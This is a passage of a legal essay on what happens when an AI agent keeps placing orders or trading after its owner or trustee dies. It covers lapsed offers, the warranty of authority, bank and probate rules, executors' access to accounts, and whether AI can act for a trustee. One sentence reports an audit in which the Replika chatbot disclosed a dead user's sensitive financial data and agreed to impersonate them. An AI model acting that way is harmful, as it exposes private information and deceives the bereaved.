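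On this view, neither the $1,200 order nor the $1,500 order creates a contract. Even if the attribution statutes make each order the owner's own act, there may still be no offer for the wholesaler to accept. Any offer she made while alive lapsed when she died, and after her death there was nobody to make one. The $800 order could also have failed if the wholesaler had waited until after her death to accept it.

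Death does not generally cancel a person's existing contracts. Oregon Realtors, a trade association, says that they typically bind the dead person's heirs. So if the owner had signed a contract to buy beans every week, the agent's later orders would only arrange deliveries that the estate already had to pay for.

An ordinary credit account is different because it lets the customer buy without obliging her to. The closest comparison may be a guarantee of someone else's future debts. According to Page's *Lapse Of Offer By Death Or Insanity Of Offeror*, the guarantor's death ends such a guarantee for debts that arise afterwards.

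An option that someone has paid for also survives the principal's death. Suppose another café had paid the owner $50 for the right to buy her espresso machine for $2,000 by the end of the month. The $50 bought a promise to keep the offer open, so the other café can still accept after her death. It could presumably send its acceptance through her AI agent, because the agent would not have to decide anything on her behalf.

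Ricks (2004), in *The Death of Offers*, uses the name "dying offer rule" for the rule that an ordinary offer lapses when the person who made it dies. Academics have attacked the rule for at least a century as a leftover from the time when a contract required an actual meeting of minds. Under modern law, a contract generally depends on what people appeared to agree to, not on their private thoughts. Courts have mostly kept the rule, although a few, including some in Alabama, Connecticut and Louisiana, have required notice of the death for the offer to lapse.

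Ricks thinks the rule usually produces fair results, but for bad reasons. If the other party learns of the death before accepting, no contract should follow. If they accept without knowing of the death but spend nothing, they lose only the gain they expected. Cases are harder when the other party reasonably spends money before learning of the death. Ricks would let them recover that spending where justice requires it, but not the profit they expected.

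The $1,200 order is a case of this kind. If the beans cost the wholesaler $900 and delivery cost $60, Ricks's approach could give it up to $960, less the value of any beans it got back, but not the remaining $240. The wholesaler would get nothing on this basis for the $1,500 order, which it shipped after learning of the death. Separately, a court would be unlikely to let the estate keep either delivery for free.

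The first Restatement of Contracts was meant to treat death the same way agency law did. As Ricks recounts, Samuel Williston's original draft kept an offer open if the other party did not know about the offeror's death. The American Law Institute's Council reversed this, and Williston accepted the change partly because he thought it vital that the two bodies of law be consistent. The two have differed since 2006, when the new Restatement of Agency began to require notice of the death.

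Because of this difference, the tool view of AI agents helps the wholesaler while the owner is alive, since she bears the risk of unexpected orders, but helps her estate after she dies. The wholesaler then does better if it can persuade a court to apply agency law by analogy, because it can rely on not having known that she had died.

### The missing warranty of authority

When a human agent lacks authority, the third party can often sue the agent instead of the principal. The agent impliedly promises that the authority exists, a promise known as the warranty of authority. English courts established it in *Collen v Wright* (1857). Liability is strict, which was unusual for a purely financial loss, as Reynolds notes in *Breach of Warranty of Authority in Modern Times*.

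The leading case on authority that ends without the agent's knowledge is *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910). Higgins's *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions* recounts how a firm of solicitors was defending Toynbee against a defamation claim when he became insane, before the claimant had issued the writ. The solicitors did not know and filed a defence for him. By the time the truth emerged, the claimant had spent money on legally void proceedings. The Court of Appeal ordered the solicitors to pay her costs personally, although one of the three judges agreed only reluctantly. The official case summary, which Today's Conveyancer quotes, covers authority ended by "death or lunacy".

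Higgins contrasts this with *Drew v Nunn* (1879), in which a husband had led a shopkeeper to believe that his wife could buy on his credit. The husband became insane, his wife bought boots and shoes, and he had to pay for them after he recovered. Higgins finds the two decisions hard to reconcile, partly because the judges confused an agent's authority with the agent's power to bind the principal. If the power survives, the third party can sue the principal and does not need the warranty.

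Under the American rule in section 6.10 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a person who claims to contract for someone else but lacks the power to bind them gives an implied warranty of authority. The third party can recover its losses, including the benefit it expected from the contract. It cannot recover if the principal ratifies the deal, if the agent made clear that there was no warranty, or if the third party knew that the agent lacked actual authority.

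Under the old rule, a human buyer would have to compensate the wholesaler for the $1,200 order even if the buyer did not know that the café's owner was dead. That rule would protect the estate at the agent's expense. Under section 3.07, the order would bind the estate, so the wholesaler would not need the warranty. The warranty would not help the wholesaler with the $1,500 order under either rule, because the wholesaler knew that the owner had died.

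An AI agent that buys goods cannot give the warranty of authority or pay damages for breaching it. So even if a court applies the rest of the old rule, the result is different. The estate is still not liable, but the wholesaler no longer has an agent it can sue.

The wholesaler might try to sue the provider instead, but it would have to show that the provider, and not just its customer, had claimed authority to place the order. That is plausible for a shopping service that buys in its own name "for" a customer, but much less so for a company that only supplies a model. A provider could also disclaim the warranty, as human agents can. The Law Gazette lists an agent's disclaimer among the reasons no warranty would arise.

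### The ten-day rule for banks

Banks faced a version of this problem long before AI agents, because a customer may die before the bank carries out their instructions. American law addresses it in section 4-405 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on commercial transactions that the states have enacted. Under Hawaii's version, *Death or incompetence of customer* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, a bank keeps its authority to pay after a customer dies until it knows of the death and has had a reasonable opportunity to act on it.

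Even after learning of the death, the bank may pay checks for ten days after the date of death if the customer wrote them on or before that date. Anyone who claims an interest in the account, such as a relative or creditor, can order the bank to stop payment. According to the official comments, the bank does not have to decide whether the claim is valid.

The drafters thought it would be "completely unworkable" for banks to verify that every customer was still alive. They also reasoned that checks written shortly before death usually pay an existing debt, so making each holder claim against the estate would be a useless formality. The rule protects only the bank, so an executor can still try to recover the money from the person who received it.

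Electronic transfers have a similar rule without the ten-day period. Under section 4-A-211 of the New York Uniform Commercial Code, the sender's death does not revoke a payment order unless the bank knows of the death and has a reasonable opportunity to act before accepting the order.

These rules could be a good model for automated payments by AI agents, although no one has enacted them for that purpose. They do not depend on what information the software has. A bank or payment company could continue in good faith until it learned of the death, then block new purchases but still pay the owner's existing debts. Any relative could stop the payments with a single message. A false message would be a nuisance, but much less harmful than one that transferred the account to a thief.

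The ten-day period should not extend to new purchases. It is justified for checks because there is rarely any reason to refuse one written for an existing debt, but that reasoning does not cover an agent that is still choosing what to buy. An agent could also make thousands of payments in ten days, so a limit on total spending may be more useful than a limit on time. Legislators have chosen very different periods for other kinds of authority. For example, the South Carolina Code of Laws protects certain acts under a power of attorney for up to nine months after the principal's death.

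### The three orders compared

The table below applies each rule to the café's orders. It assumes that the agent had no notice of the death and the executor has not adopted any of the orders. For the bank rule, it also assumes that the agent paid for each order by check from the owner's account and that the bank learned of the death on day 9.

| Rule | $800, day before death | $1,200, day 3 | $1,500, day 12 | What the estate owes under the contracts |
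|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old common-law rule | Binds the estate | Does not bind the estate; a human agent would owe compensation, but software cannot | Does not bind the estate; no warranty claim, because the wholesaler knew | $800 |
| Restatement (Third) of Agency, sections 3.07 and 3.11, by analogy | Binds the estate | Binds the estate | Does not bind the estate | $2,000 |
| Uniform Power of Attorney Act, section 110, if a human holding a written power used the software in good faith | Binds the estate | Binds the estate | Does not bind the estate | $2,000 |
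| Tool view, with section 48 on lapsed offers | Binds the estate | No contract; perhaps a claim for the wholesaler's spending | No contract | $800 |
| Supply contract that the owner signed while alive, committing her to all three purchases | Binds the estate | Binds the estate | Binds the estate | $3,500 |
| UCC section 4-405 | Bank may pay until day 10, unless someone stops it | Bank may pay until it knows and has had time to act, if the check is otherwise valid | Bank may not pay | Rule does not decide this |

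Unless there is a supply contract, the rules lead to different results only for the $1,200 order. The Restatement's result seems the fairest, because the wholesaler could not have known about the death and the owner chose to leave an agent running on her credit. The family can also limit the loss fairly easily by telling the wholesaler. But a court that treats the agent strictly as a tool could reach the opposite result, and the wording of section 48 would support that result.

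The method of payment may matter more than any of this. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) observes that when a consumer disputes a card payment made by an AI agent, the card issuer must credit the account after a reasonable investigation, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. If the agent had paid for the $1,200 order with the owner's personal card, a successful dispute could leave the wholesaler unpaid even if the contract was valid. The wholesaler would then have to decide whether recovering $1,200 justified a claim against the estate.

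## What executors inherit, and who bears the losses

The personal representative has to find the agent, stop it and settle its bills, whether or not orders placed after the death bind the estate. The representative may not take office for days or months, and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

### The gap before anyone takes charge

In England, much depends on whether the owner left a will, because an executor's authority comes from the will and not from probate, the court's confirmation of it. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, explained this in a judgment on the legal database Indian Kanoon. Personal property passes to the executor at death, so the executor can even sue before obtaining probate. If the café's owner had named an executor, that person could lawfully switch off the agent the same afternoon, although a bank would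 probably want to see the grant of probate before cooperating.

If there is no will, the property vests in the Public Trustee until a court appoints an administrator. But *Administration of Estates Act 1925, Section 9* imposes no duty or liability on the Public Trustee, who therefore has no reason to look for a trading agent. The family is not in charge either. Estates Gazette's *Succession* reports that in *Clarion Housing Association v Carter* (2021), the High Court held that a person entitled to inherit without a will gets no immediate interest in the estate's property.

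This gap can last for years. In the Privy Council's *Mohan Jogie v Angela Sealy (Trinidad and Tobago)* (2022), a woman had died in December 2006 and her daughter became an administrator only in November 2012. Lord Burrows pointed out that the daughter could quickly have obtained a limited grant to preserve the assets. Such a grant is probably the best tool English law offers when an agent is losing money. Suing without a grant is risky. In *Ingall v Moran* (1944), a father sued as administrator of his son's estate before he had obtained the grant. The later grant did not make his claim valid, and by then it was too late to start a new one.

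In the United States, the main model is the Uniform Probate Code, which some states have enacted in full and others in part. Under the code, property passes at death to the heirs or the people named in the will, subject to the representative's right to administer it. The representative's powers begin only on appointment. An ordinary informal appointment cannot happen until 120 hours after the death, though an emergency appointment of a special administrator can be faster. So the café's order on the third day would normally arrive before anyone had the power to cancel it.

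### Keeping the good trades and rejecting the bad

Section 3-701 of the code, which Minnesota has enacted, reduces the effect of the gap in two ways. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Time of Accrual of Duties and Powers*, a representative's powers "relate back", so acts that benefited the estate before her appointment count as if she had done them afterwards. She may also ratify what other people did on the estate's behalf, if a representative could properly have done it. The first rule would protect an executor who cancelled the agent's subscription on the second day, but only the second rule could cover the agent's own trades.

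English law has a similar doctrine. In *Jogie*, Lord Burrows quoted an 1853 judgment under which relation back exists only where the act is "for the benefit of the estate". Together, these rules seem to let a representative collect the agent's gains and disown its losses.

In practice she has much less freedom than that. Whether an act is proper depends on the kind of act, not its outcome. Buying beans for a café that is still open is proper, while speculating with money that creditors are waiting for is not, even if the bet pays off. The estate would still have a strong claim to the profit, because the agent used the estate's money to earn it. A court would also have to decide that software can be one of the "others" whose acts the representative may ratify.

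Agency law further limits an executor's ability to pick and choose. Section 4.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires a ratification to cover the whole of a transaction, so an executor who accepts the beans also accepts the price. She can treat unrelated trades separately, but probably not a purchase and the hedge the agent bought to protect it. Under section 4.05, she cannot ratify once circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to hold the other side to the deal. So she could not wait three months to see which unfinished deals had become profitable.

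The right to reject may be of little use for trades on an exchange. Suppose an agent makes three trades during the gap, gaining $4,000, losing $9,000 and gaining $1,000. All three settle within days, and the account is $4,000 smaller. To reject the second trade, the representative would have to get $9,000 back from a broker, or from a stranger who did nothing wrong. Rejection is much more useful against a bill the estate has not yet paid.

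### Taking control of the agent

After her appointment, the representative needs access to the agent's accounts. Most US states have enacted some version of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015). The act covers "digital assets", meaning electronic records in which a person has a right or interest, but not the money or other property that the records describe. A representative can use it to obtain online bank statements, but her power to move the money comes from ordinary probate law.

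The executor's access depends largely on where the agent runs. If it runs on the owner's laptop, she may open the laptop and everything stored on it, including the agent's memory files, settings and any saved passwords. The act makes her an authorised user under state laws against computer trespass, although its drafters warned that federal courts may not treat that status as decisive under federal law.

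If a company hosts the agent, the company can give the executor full access, give her enough access for her task, or just send her a copy of the records. A copy would help her work out what the agent had done, but she could not use it to stop the agent. She may also not get all of the agent's memory, because the act withholds the content of a dead user's messages unless the user consented or a court orders disclosure. By default, she gets only a log of who wrote to whom and when. The drafters were thinking of email and texts between people. It is unclear whether an owner's instructions to an AI model count as messages under the act, and a cautious company could refuse to release them.

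An executor who has the agent's credentials may not have the right to use them. The act forbids a representative to impersonate the user, so an executor who keeps ordering through the dead owner's login as if the owner were alive risks violating it. If an employee ran the agent on an employer's systems in the ordinary course of business, the act does not apply, and the employee's representative has to negotiate with the employer.

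The act's most useful provision may be the right to ask for an account to be closed. The representative sends a death certificate and proof of her appointment, and in the model text the company then has 60 days to comply. A trading agent that lost $500 a day could lose $30,000 in that time. The company may also refuse if it knows of any lawful access to the account after it received her request. That exception makes sense if two people share the account, but a company might mistake an agent's hourly logins for a second person's. Because closure could be delayed or refused, she should contact the bank, the broker and the agent's regular suppliers first.

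### What the AI companies' terms provide

Neither OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) nor Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) has a clause on the death of a user. Both make the user responsible for everything that happens under the account and forbid sharing the login. Paid plans renew until someone cancels them. Both companies reserve the right to close accounts after a year of inactivity, but only accounts without a paid plan.

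An heir cannot simply take over the account, because OpenAI treats any transfer by the user as void and Anthropic allows one only with its consent. OpenAI's *Business terms*, which apply to agents that developers build on its models, also prohibit transferring API keys, the codes that give a program access to a model. Unused credit may also be lost, because under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* prepaid credits generally expire after a year and the company does not recognise gifts or sales of them.

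OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* describes a procedure for the families of dead users. A relative who is authorised to manage the dead person's Apple or Google account can cancel a subscription there. Otherwise, the relative can contact OpenAI without access to the dead person's email. The company reviews the charge separately from any request to delete the account, so ending the payments may not close the account.

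Deleting an OpenAI account cuts off both ChatGPT and the API, so it would stop an agent that depends on them. But OpenAI then deletes most of the data within 30 days, and that data may be the best evidence of what the agent did. Closing a Google account carries a similar risk. According to Google's *Submit a request regarding a deceased user's account*, the company cannot hand over an account's contents after processing a request to close it, and it never gives out passwords. A careful representative would cut off the agent's money, get a copy of its records and only then close the account.

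A relative with the password can destroy this evidence before anyone is appointed. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) reports a preliminary audit of how two chatbots responded to requests about dead users. ChatGPT referred most requests to OpenAI, but indicated that someone with access to the account could delete its history without proving the death. Replika, a companion chatbot, disclosed sensitive personal and financial information and agreed to impersonate the dead person.

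### The estate's debts and the representative's own

Once the agent is stopped, the representative must deal with the people the agent left unpaid. Under section 3-803 of the Uniform Probate Code, creditors must normally present debts from before the death within a year of it, or sooner if the representative gives them the proper notice. If a claim arises after the death, a creditor who made a contract with the representative has four months from the date the representative's performance was due. Any other creditor has four months from when the claim arose or a year from the death, whichever is later.

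An agent that nobody has stopped can therefore create new claims after the main deadline has passed. If it harms someone fourteen months after the death, the victim has until the eighteenth month to claim. By then the heirs may have received the whole estate, in which case the victim can pursue each heir for up to the value of their share.

Section 3-808 separates these debts from the representative's own. She is not personally liable on a contract she properly makes for the estate unless she fails to reveal that she is acting as representative and to identify the estate. For civil wrongs, and for obligations that come from owning or controlling the estate's property, she is personally liable only if she was at fault. The creditor can claim against the estate whether or not she is personally liable.

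Under the rule on contracts, an executor who knowingly leaves an agent running could be personally liable. The café's agent orders in the dead owner's name, so its orders don't disclose the executor's role or the estate. If a court decided that the executor had adopted the software as her own way of ordering, she might owe the wholesaler personally. No court seems to have considered the point, but she could easily reduce the risk by telling the wholesaler and putting the account in the estate's name. These steps would protect her less in England, where executors are generally liable on the contracts they make and then reimburse themselves from the estate, if it has enough money.

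### When leaving the agent running is a breach of duty

A representative under the code owes the same standard of care as a trustee, and she must pay for losses her breach of duty causes. Her duties begin on appointment, so she would not ordinarily be liable for what the agent lost before then, unless she had already been interfering with the property.

She doesn't have to shut everything down immediately. Section 3-715 allows her to continue an unincorporated business for up to four months if that is a reasonable way to preserve its value, and for longer with a court's approval. If the café stays open, letting the agent keep ordering beans could be sensible, perhaps with a limit of $300 a week. Leaving a trading agent with access to the whole estate, even for a few days, is much harder to justify.

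If the executor does not know about the agent, the question is whether she should have found it. A monthly payment to an AI company and dozens of trades dated after the funeral would appear on statements that any competent representative reads. After finding the agent, she needs time to learn what it does. Stopping it halfway through a strategy can cause a loss, for example if it has sold one half of a hedged position and still holds the other. The safest course is usually to block new positions at once and take advice on how to close the existing ones.

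A representative may also want her own AI agent to sort the dead person's papers or sell their possessions. Section 3-715 lets her employ "persons", including investment advisers and agents, and "act without independent investigation upon their recommendations". Software is not a person, so she probably cannot rely on this protection and has to check the work herself. Under the digital assets act she owes a duty of confidentiality, which she could breach by uploading private correspondence to a service that trains its models on it.

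The AI companies' terms also set limits. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid relying on its service to buy or sell securities. OpenAI's terms forbid using output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, which would arguably cover rejecting someone's claim against the estate.

### A $50,000 estate whose agent loses $30,000

Suppose a man dies without a will in a state that has enacted the code. He leaves $50,000 in a brokerage account and $40,000 in unsecured debts. His trading agent loses $30,000 before a court appoints his sister as representative. Assume there are no funeral or administration costs and all creditors rank equally.

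| What happens to the $30,000 | Left in the estate | Creditors receive | Heirs receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never loses it | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| The sister recovers nothing | $20,000 | $20,000, or 50 cents on the dollar | Nothing |
| She recovers $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000, or 75 cents on the dollar | Nothing |
| She recovers $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | Nothing |
| She recovers it all but spends $6,000 on lawyers | $44,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
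| She recovers it all at no cost | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |

The creditors lose $20,000 and the heirs lose $10,000, though the creditors had no say in whether the man used a trading agent. The creditors also receive the first $20,000 of any recovery. In an actual estate they would receive less, because section 3-805 puts the costs of administration and the funeral ahead of their claims. If those costs came to $8,000, the creditors would share $12,000, or 30 cents on the dollar.

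This division gives the heirs a bad incentive to let the agent keep trading. With $20,000 left and $40,000 owed, they have nothing more to lose, and they gain if the account climbs above $40,000. If the sister is an heir, she should be especially careful to stop the agent, because a court would probably see further trading as a gamble with the creditors' money.

The result also depends on the form of the loss. Suppose the agent had left the $50,000 untouched but run up a new, unsecured debt of $30,000 to the broker. If that debt binds the estate, there is $50,000 to pay $70,000 of claims, so each creditor gets about 71 cents on the dollar. The original creditors receive $28,571, the broker $21,429 and the heirs nothing. If the debt does not bind the estate, the original creditors are paid in full, the heirs get $10,000 and the broker bears the whole loss. In practice, a broker usually holds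 the customer's account as security and would take its $30,000 first, leaving everyone else with the amounts in the second row of the table.

The sister has few people worth suing. The software owns nothing, and the traders on the other side of its deals usually bought and sold in good faith. She owed no duty before her appointment as executor. If she then learned of the agent and did nothing for two weeks while it lost another $5,000, she would probably owe the estate that $5,000, but not the original $30,000.

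The AI company is solvent, but its terms limit, as far as the law allows, what the estate can recover. OpenAI's cap is the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's is the greater of $100 and six months' payments. On a plan that costs $20 a month, the caps would be $240 and $120. Anthropic could also argue that the man should not have been using its consumer service to trade securities.

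A relative who logged in after the death and told the agent to take bigger risks would be a better defendant, since people who meddle with a dead person's property can be liable for the damage. The broker may also be liable, especially if it knew of the death and kept accepting orders. Under section 8-507 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a broker that transfers a customer's securities on an ineffective order has to restore them. The sister could argue that the agent's orders were ineffective after the man died, but whether it still had authority to place them is unsettled. If all these claims fail, the creditors and heirs bear the loss.

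### What the heirs actually receive

After settling the debts, the representative distributes what is left. An heir can inherit the laptop, the program files, a cryptocurrency wallet and perhaps a copy of the agent's memory. The accounts the agent needed to run usually don't pass to the heir, who would have to open new ones and in effect restart the agent as its new principal.

Some heirs will not want the agent. Hu and Fangting list refusal among the open problems of their imagined inheritance standard, and ask what would happen to an agent that nobody accepts. Under existing law, an heir can generally disclaim an inheritance, and it then passes to the next person in line. If everyone refuses, the representative still has the agent, and the obvious answer is to shut it down before closing the estate.

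### Planning before death

The owner can prevent most of these problems fairly easily. In a will, the owner can identify the agent, say whether the executor should stop it, and consent to the release of its messages. Under the digital assets act, instructions in a will override a company's standard terms, although a choice the owner made through the company's online tool overrides the will. But the family may not read the will for a week, and it is a poor place for passwords because it normally becomes public during probate.

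It therefore helps to name a successor who can act at once. For a business account, this might be a second administrator with their own login. A consumer account is harder because the terms forbid sharing it, but the owner can still leave someone a list of the agent's accounts and the suppliers to call. A power of attorney will not help, since it ordinarily ends at the owner's death.

An inactivity switch acts when the owner has been silent for a set period, so no one needs to report the death. Google's *About Inactive Account Manager* describes the best-known example, in which the user chooses a waiting period and up to ten people who will receive a message or selected data once it has passed. The University of Manitoba's Digital Death Directory notes that the trigger is inactivity, not a death certificate.

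This design could fail for someone with an AI agent. Google looks for signs of life such as sign-ins and Gmail use. If automated use counts, an agent that emails a supplier every Thursday could keep its dead owner's account active indefinitely. A switch for agents should require something the agent cannot do for the owner, such as a monthly fingerprint confirmation. If the agent loses $500 a day, a 30-day switch would still allow losses of up to $15,000, so the owner should also set a spending limit.

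Some owners may also want the switch to give away their money, for example by sending a wallet's contents to a nephew after 90 days of silence. The objection is that this passes on property at death without the safeguards of a will. England and most US states generally require a will to be written, signed and witnessed by two people, partly to prevent fraud and pressure. If the owner dies on the first day of silence, the wallet belongs to the estate for the remaining 89 days, and the executor could demand the money back from the nephew.

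Defenders of such switches can reply that the law already allows many transfers at death without a will, such as life insurance and bank accounts payable to a named person. Section 6-101 of the Uniform Probate Code accepts these and other written instruments "of a similar nature". That may be enough for a clear written agreement with a company that holds the money, but the argument is much weaker for code that the owner wrote alone. ERC-7878, an Ethereum standard for passing on digital tokens that Hu and Fangting describe, has the same difficulty, even though it provides for executors and a waiting period.

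Creditors could also object, because in the $50,000 example a switch that sent $20,000 to the nephew would leave them with nothing until the sister recovered the money. Pausing the agent and alerting someone avoids these problems because it transfers no property. A will or a trust is a better way for the owner to make gifts.

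## Trusts: AI agents used by trustees, and AI as trustee

A trust survives the death of the settlor, the person who created it, because the property already belongs to someone else. Suppose the café's owner had transferred the café to her accountant as trustee, to run for her daughter's benefit. The accountant would legally own the café, hold the account with the wholesaler as trustee, and set up the agent that orders the beans. When the owner died, the agent would still have its principal. Thursday's order would bind the accountant, who could pay for it with the trust's money.

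This works only if the trustee is in fact the agent's principal. If the agent kept using the owner's personal login, its orders would raise the same questions as any other order in a dead person's name. In the United States, the settlor of a living trust, one created during her lifetime, also commonly names herself as the first trustee. Her death then removes both settlor and trustee, and the agent has no principal until a successor trustee takes over.

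### Can a trustee delegate to software?

The main American text is the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have enacted. Section 807, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Delegation by trustee*, allows a trustee to delegate whatever a prudent trustee of comparable skill could properly delegate. The trustee must take reasonable care in choosing the delegate, setting the scope and terms of the job, and periodically reviewing the work. A trustee who does this is not liable for what the delegate does. The delegate owes the trust a duty of reasonable care and submits to the state's courts.

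Palkowski argues in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that an AI system can probably be such a delegate. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute on trust investments with a similar delegation rule, does not define "agent", and courts applying it have looked at the trustee's conduct more than the delegate's credentials. A trustee would examine the system's past performance, data sources, risk controls and vendor, then set which assets it may trade and how much risk it may take. The trustee would keep control of major decisions, such as changing the trust's objectives. Palkowski concedes that if the system's reasoning is opaque, the trustee may find it hard to prove that the system was carefully selected.

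The rest of the rule makes sense only for a delegate somebody can sue. Wyoming's version, in FindLaw's *Delegation by trustee*, allows the delegate to be made a party to a court case about its decisions. New Hampshire's, in Counsel Stack's *Delegation by Trustee to an Agent*, allows delegation "to any person". Software cannot owe a duty of care or appear as a defendant. Brown reaches the same conclusion for England in *AI and trusteeship*. The Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees appoint agents for certain functions, but the law assumes that those agents are legal persons, so Brown thinks AI may carry out operational tasks but cannot exercise a trustee's discretion.

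The choice between these readings affects who pays. Suppose a trust loses $60,000 on a reckless trade that no prudent investor would have made.

| Who or what made the trade | If the trustee chose and monitored carefully | If the trustee did not |
|---|---|---|
| A human adviser | The adviser | The trustee, the adviser or both |
| A firm that agreed to manage the money and used AI to do it | The firm, subject to its contract | The trustee, the firm or both |
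| Software, if it counts as a delegate | Nobody, so the beneficiaries bear the loss | The trustee |
| Software, if it is the trustee's own tool | Probably the trustee, because the trade counts as the trustee's own | The trustee |

Section 807 excuses a careful trustee from liability for a delegate's actions, but it also gives the trust a claim against the delegate. If software counted as a delegate, the trustee would still be excused, and the trust would have no one to claim against. It therefore seems better to treat the software as a tool. A trustee who wants the protection of section 807 should hire a firm that accepts the duty of care. An ordinary AI subscription isn't enough, because the provider has not agreed to manage anything for the trust.

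Whichever reading a court adopts, the trustee has to monitor an AI agent more closely than they would a human adviser. A quarterly review may be enough for an adviser who trades twice a month, but an AI agent can make thousands of trades between reviews, and its provider may replace the underlying model in the meantime. But poor monitoring does not always make a trustee liable for damages. In *Nestlé v National Westminster Bank*, an English case that Brown discusses, a bank acting as trustee misread its powers and failed to review the trust's investments. The beneficiary lost because she could not prove that this had caused her a loss.

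### Recent guidance for trustees

Pension trustees in Britain have received the most specific advice. According to The Pensions Regulator's *AI plan* (May 2026), they remain accountable for decisions and outcomes even when they delegate activities to providers. They should know where AI is used on the scheme's behalf, test it before introducing it and monitor it afterwards. The plan mentions AI agents only briefly and treats their effect on pensions as highly uncertain.

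The regulator followed this on 29 October with detailed guidance containing seven principles (Professional Pensions, *TPR publishes guidance for schemes on how to use AI*, 2026). Trustees need not be experts, but they should understand enough to question how a system is used. In a survey by the consultancy Aon, 76% of 61 British defined benefit schemes reported that their trustees made some use of AI (cited in Tapper, *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own*, 2026). A court could treat this guidance as evidence of what a careful trustee does, although it does not determine who pays for a loss.

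In the United States, a training session at Stetson University (2026) covered trustees' duty to charge only reasonable fees. A trustee whose software prepares the accounts in ten minutes will struggle to justify billing for five hours.

### Who pays for the agent's contracts

A trust is generally not a legal person, so the trustee makes its contracts and creditors sue the trustee. Section 1010 of the Uniform Trust Code protects the trustee from personal liability on a proper contract if he discloses in it that he is acting as trustee. The probate code protects a personal representative in much the same way. The accountant should therefore make sure that every order the agent places identifies him as trustee. If an order carries only his name, he may owe the wholesaler personally.

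He could then seek reimbursement from the trust. Section 709 covers expenses he properly incurred, and improper ones only as far as needed to prevent the trust's unjust enrichment. If he carelessly let the agent order $5,000 worth of beans when the café could use only $1,000 worth, and the rest spoiled, he might recover only $1,000. English trustees, like English executors, are usually liable on their contracts first, so they bear any shortfall if the trust fund runs out.

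Section 1010 also follows the rule for personal representatives on civil wrongs. If the agent published a false accusation against a rival café, the rival could seek damages from the trust fund. The rival could reach the accountant's own savings only if it showed that he was personally at fault, for example because he had ignored earlier complaints.

Section 1012 protects an outsider who gives value and deals with a trustee in good faith, without knowing that the trustee is exceeding his powers. The outsider is as safe as if the trustee had acted properly, so the wholesaler does not have to read the trust document before filling an unusually large order. If software is the trustee's tool, this protection should extend to orders placed through it. The section excludes beneficiaries, so the daughter could not rely on it if she bought the café's van from the agent at half price.

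### When the trustee dies

By long-established principle, a trust does not fail for want of a trustee. Under section 704 of the Uniform Trust Code, a vacancy goes first to the person named in the trust document. If no one is named, the main beneficiaries can choose someone unanimously, and if they don't, a court appoints a trustee. If there was a second trustee, the vacancy doesn't have to be filled, and the surviving trustee can take control of the agent. Having a trust company as trustee avoids the problem of death, though the company can be dissolved.

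The principle preserves the trust but does not provide anyone to supervise the agent. Suppose the accountant was the only trustee and the daughter takes three weeks to find the clause naming his successor. A trustee who resigns must normally protect the property until he hands it over, which a dead trustee cannot do. The court can appoint a temporary fiduciary in an emergency, but someone has to know about the emergency and ask. In England, the Trustee Act 1925 allows the personal representatives of a sole trustee to use his powers until new trustees take office. They may therefore be able to stop the agent lawfully, but the act does not require them to step in.

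Meanwhile the agent may send the wholesaler another $1,200 order. Section 1012 also protects anyone who gives value and deals in good faith with a former trustee without knowing that the trusteeship has ended. The drafters were presumably thinking of a trustee who had resigned or been removed, but a court could reasonably extend the rule to a dead trustee's software. If it did, and the agent had paid on delivery, the wholesaler could keep the money. An unpaid wholesaler might not be able to use the section to make the trust pay, because it only protects the wholesaler from liability. The wholesaler would probably have to rely on the Restatement's rule on notice, applied by analogy, or on a successor trustee accepting the order.

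A trading agent could do more damage in three weeks. Any losses would come out of the trust fund, so the beneficiaries would bear them unless the successor could recover the money from someone, such as the estate of the accountant who had been trustee. He may have committed a breach of trust before he died if he gave an agent access to all of a $400,000 fund and left nobody able to stop it. The estate's defence would be much stronger if he had kept only $5,000 in the agent's account and given the successor a way to close it.

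### Solum's thought experiment

If human trustees die, resign and occasionally steal, a settlor might prefer a trustee that does none of these things. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether an AI could serve, decades before his blog carried McCullagh's abstract. He was less interested in the law of the day than in what the law should do, and imagined the human trustee's role shrinking in three stages:

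1. A program helps a human trustee run many simple trusts. It buys publicly traded securities, pays the beneficiaries and files tax returns, while the human reviews its work and makes the final investment decisions.
2. The program becomes the better investor, so settlors instruct their trustees to follow its advice. One human can now administer thousands of trusts, mostly by signing documents. If a beneficiary threatens to sue, the program drafts a report and a letter to the lawyers.
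3. A settlor leaves out the human and names the program as trustee. This saves the fee, and no human can embezzle the money or override a good investment decision.

Solum assumed a trust that left little to the trustee's discretion and a program that could invest competently. He then considered two main objections.

The responsibility objection is that an AI trustee cannot compensate the trust for its own mistakes or be punished for them. Solum replied that an AI could buy insurance against carelessness, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. The insurance would then compensate the beneficiaries, which is the main purpose of civil liability.

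Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and a program cannot go to jail. Solum answered that a system incapable of theft does not need deterring from it, which would be a reason to prefer the AI. He admitted that this answer holds only if the purpose of punishment is deterrence. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, or to teach everyone else a lesson, it is hard to say what punishing a program would mean. He pointed out that corporations raise similar difficulties and can still serve as trustees.

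The judgement objection is that following a program, however elaborate, is different from exercising discretion. Solum divided it into three problems, the first of which is changed circumstances. In an example from the Restatement of Trusts, a settlor instructs the trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, and then a revolution makes them worthless. A human trustee would ask a court for permission to stop buying. Solum could easily imagine a program "cheerfully continuing to purchase Imperial Russian bonds". A trust document might let a human take over in an emergency, but the program would first have to detect the emergency.

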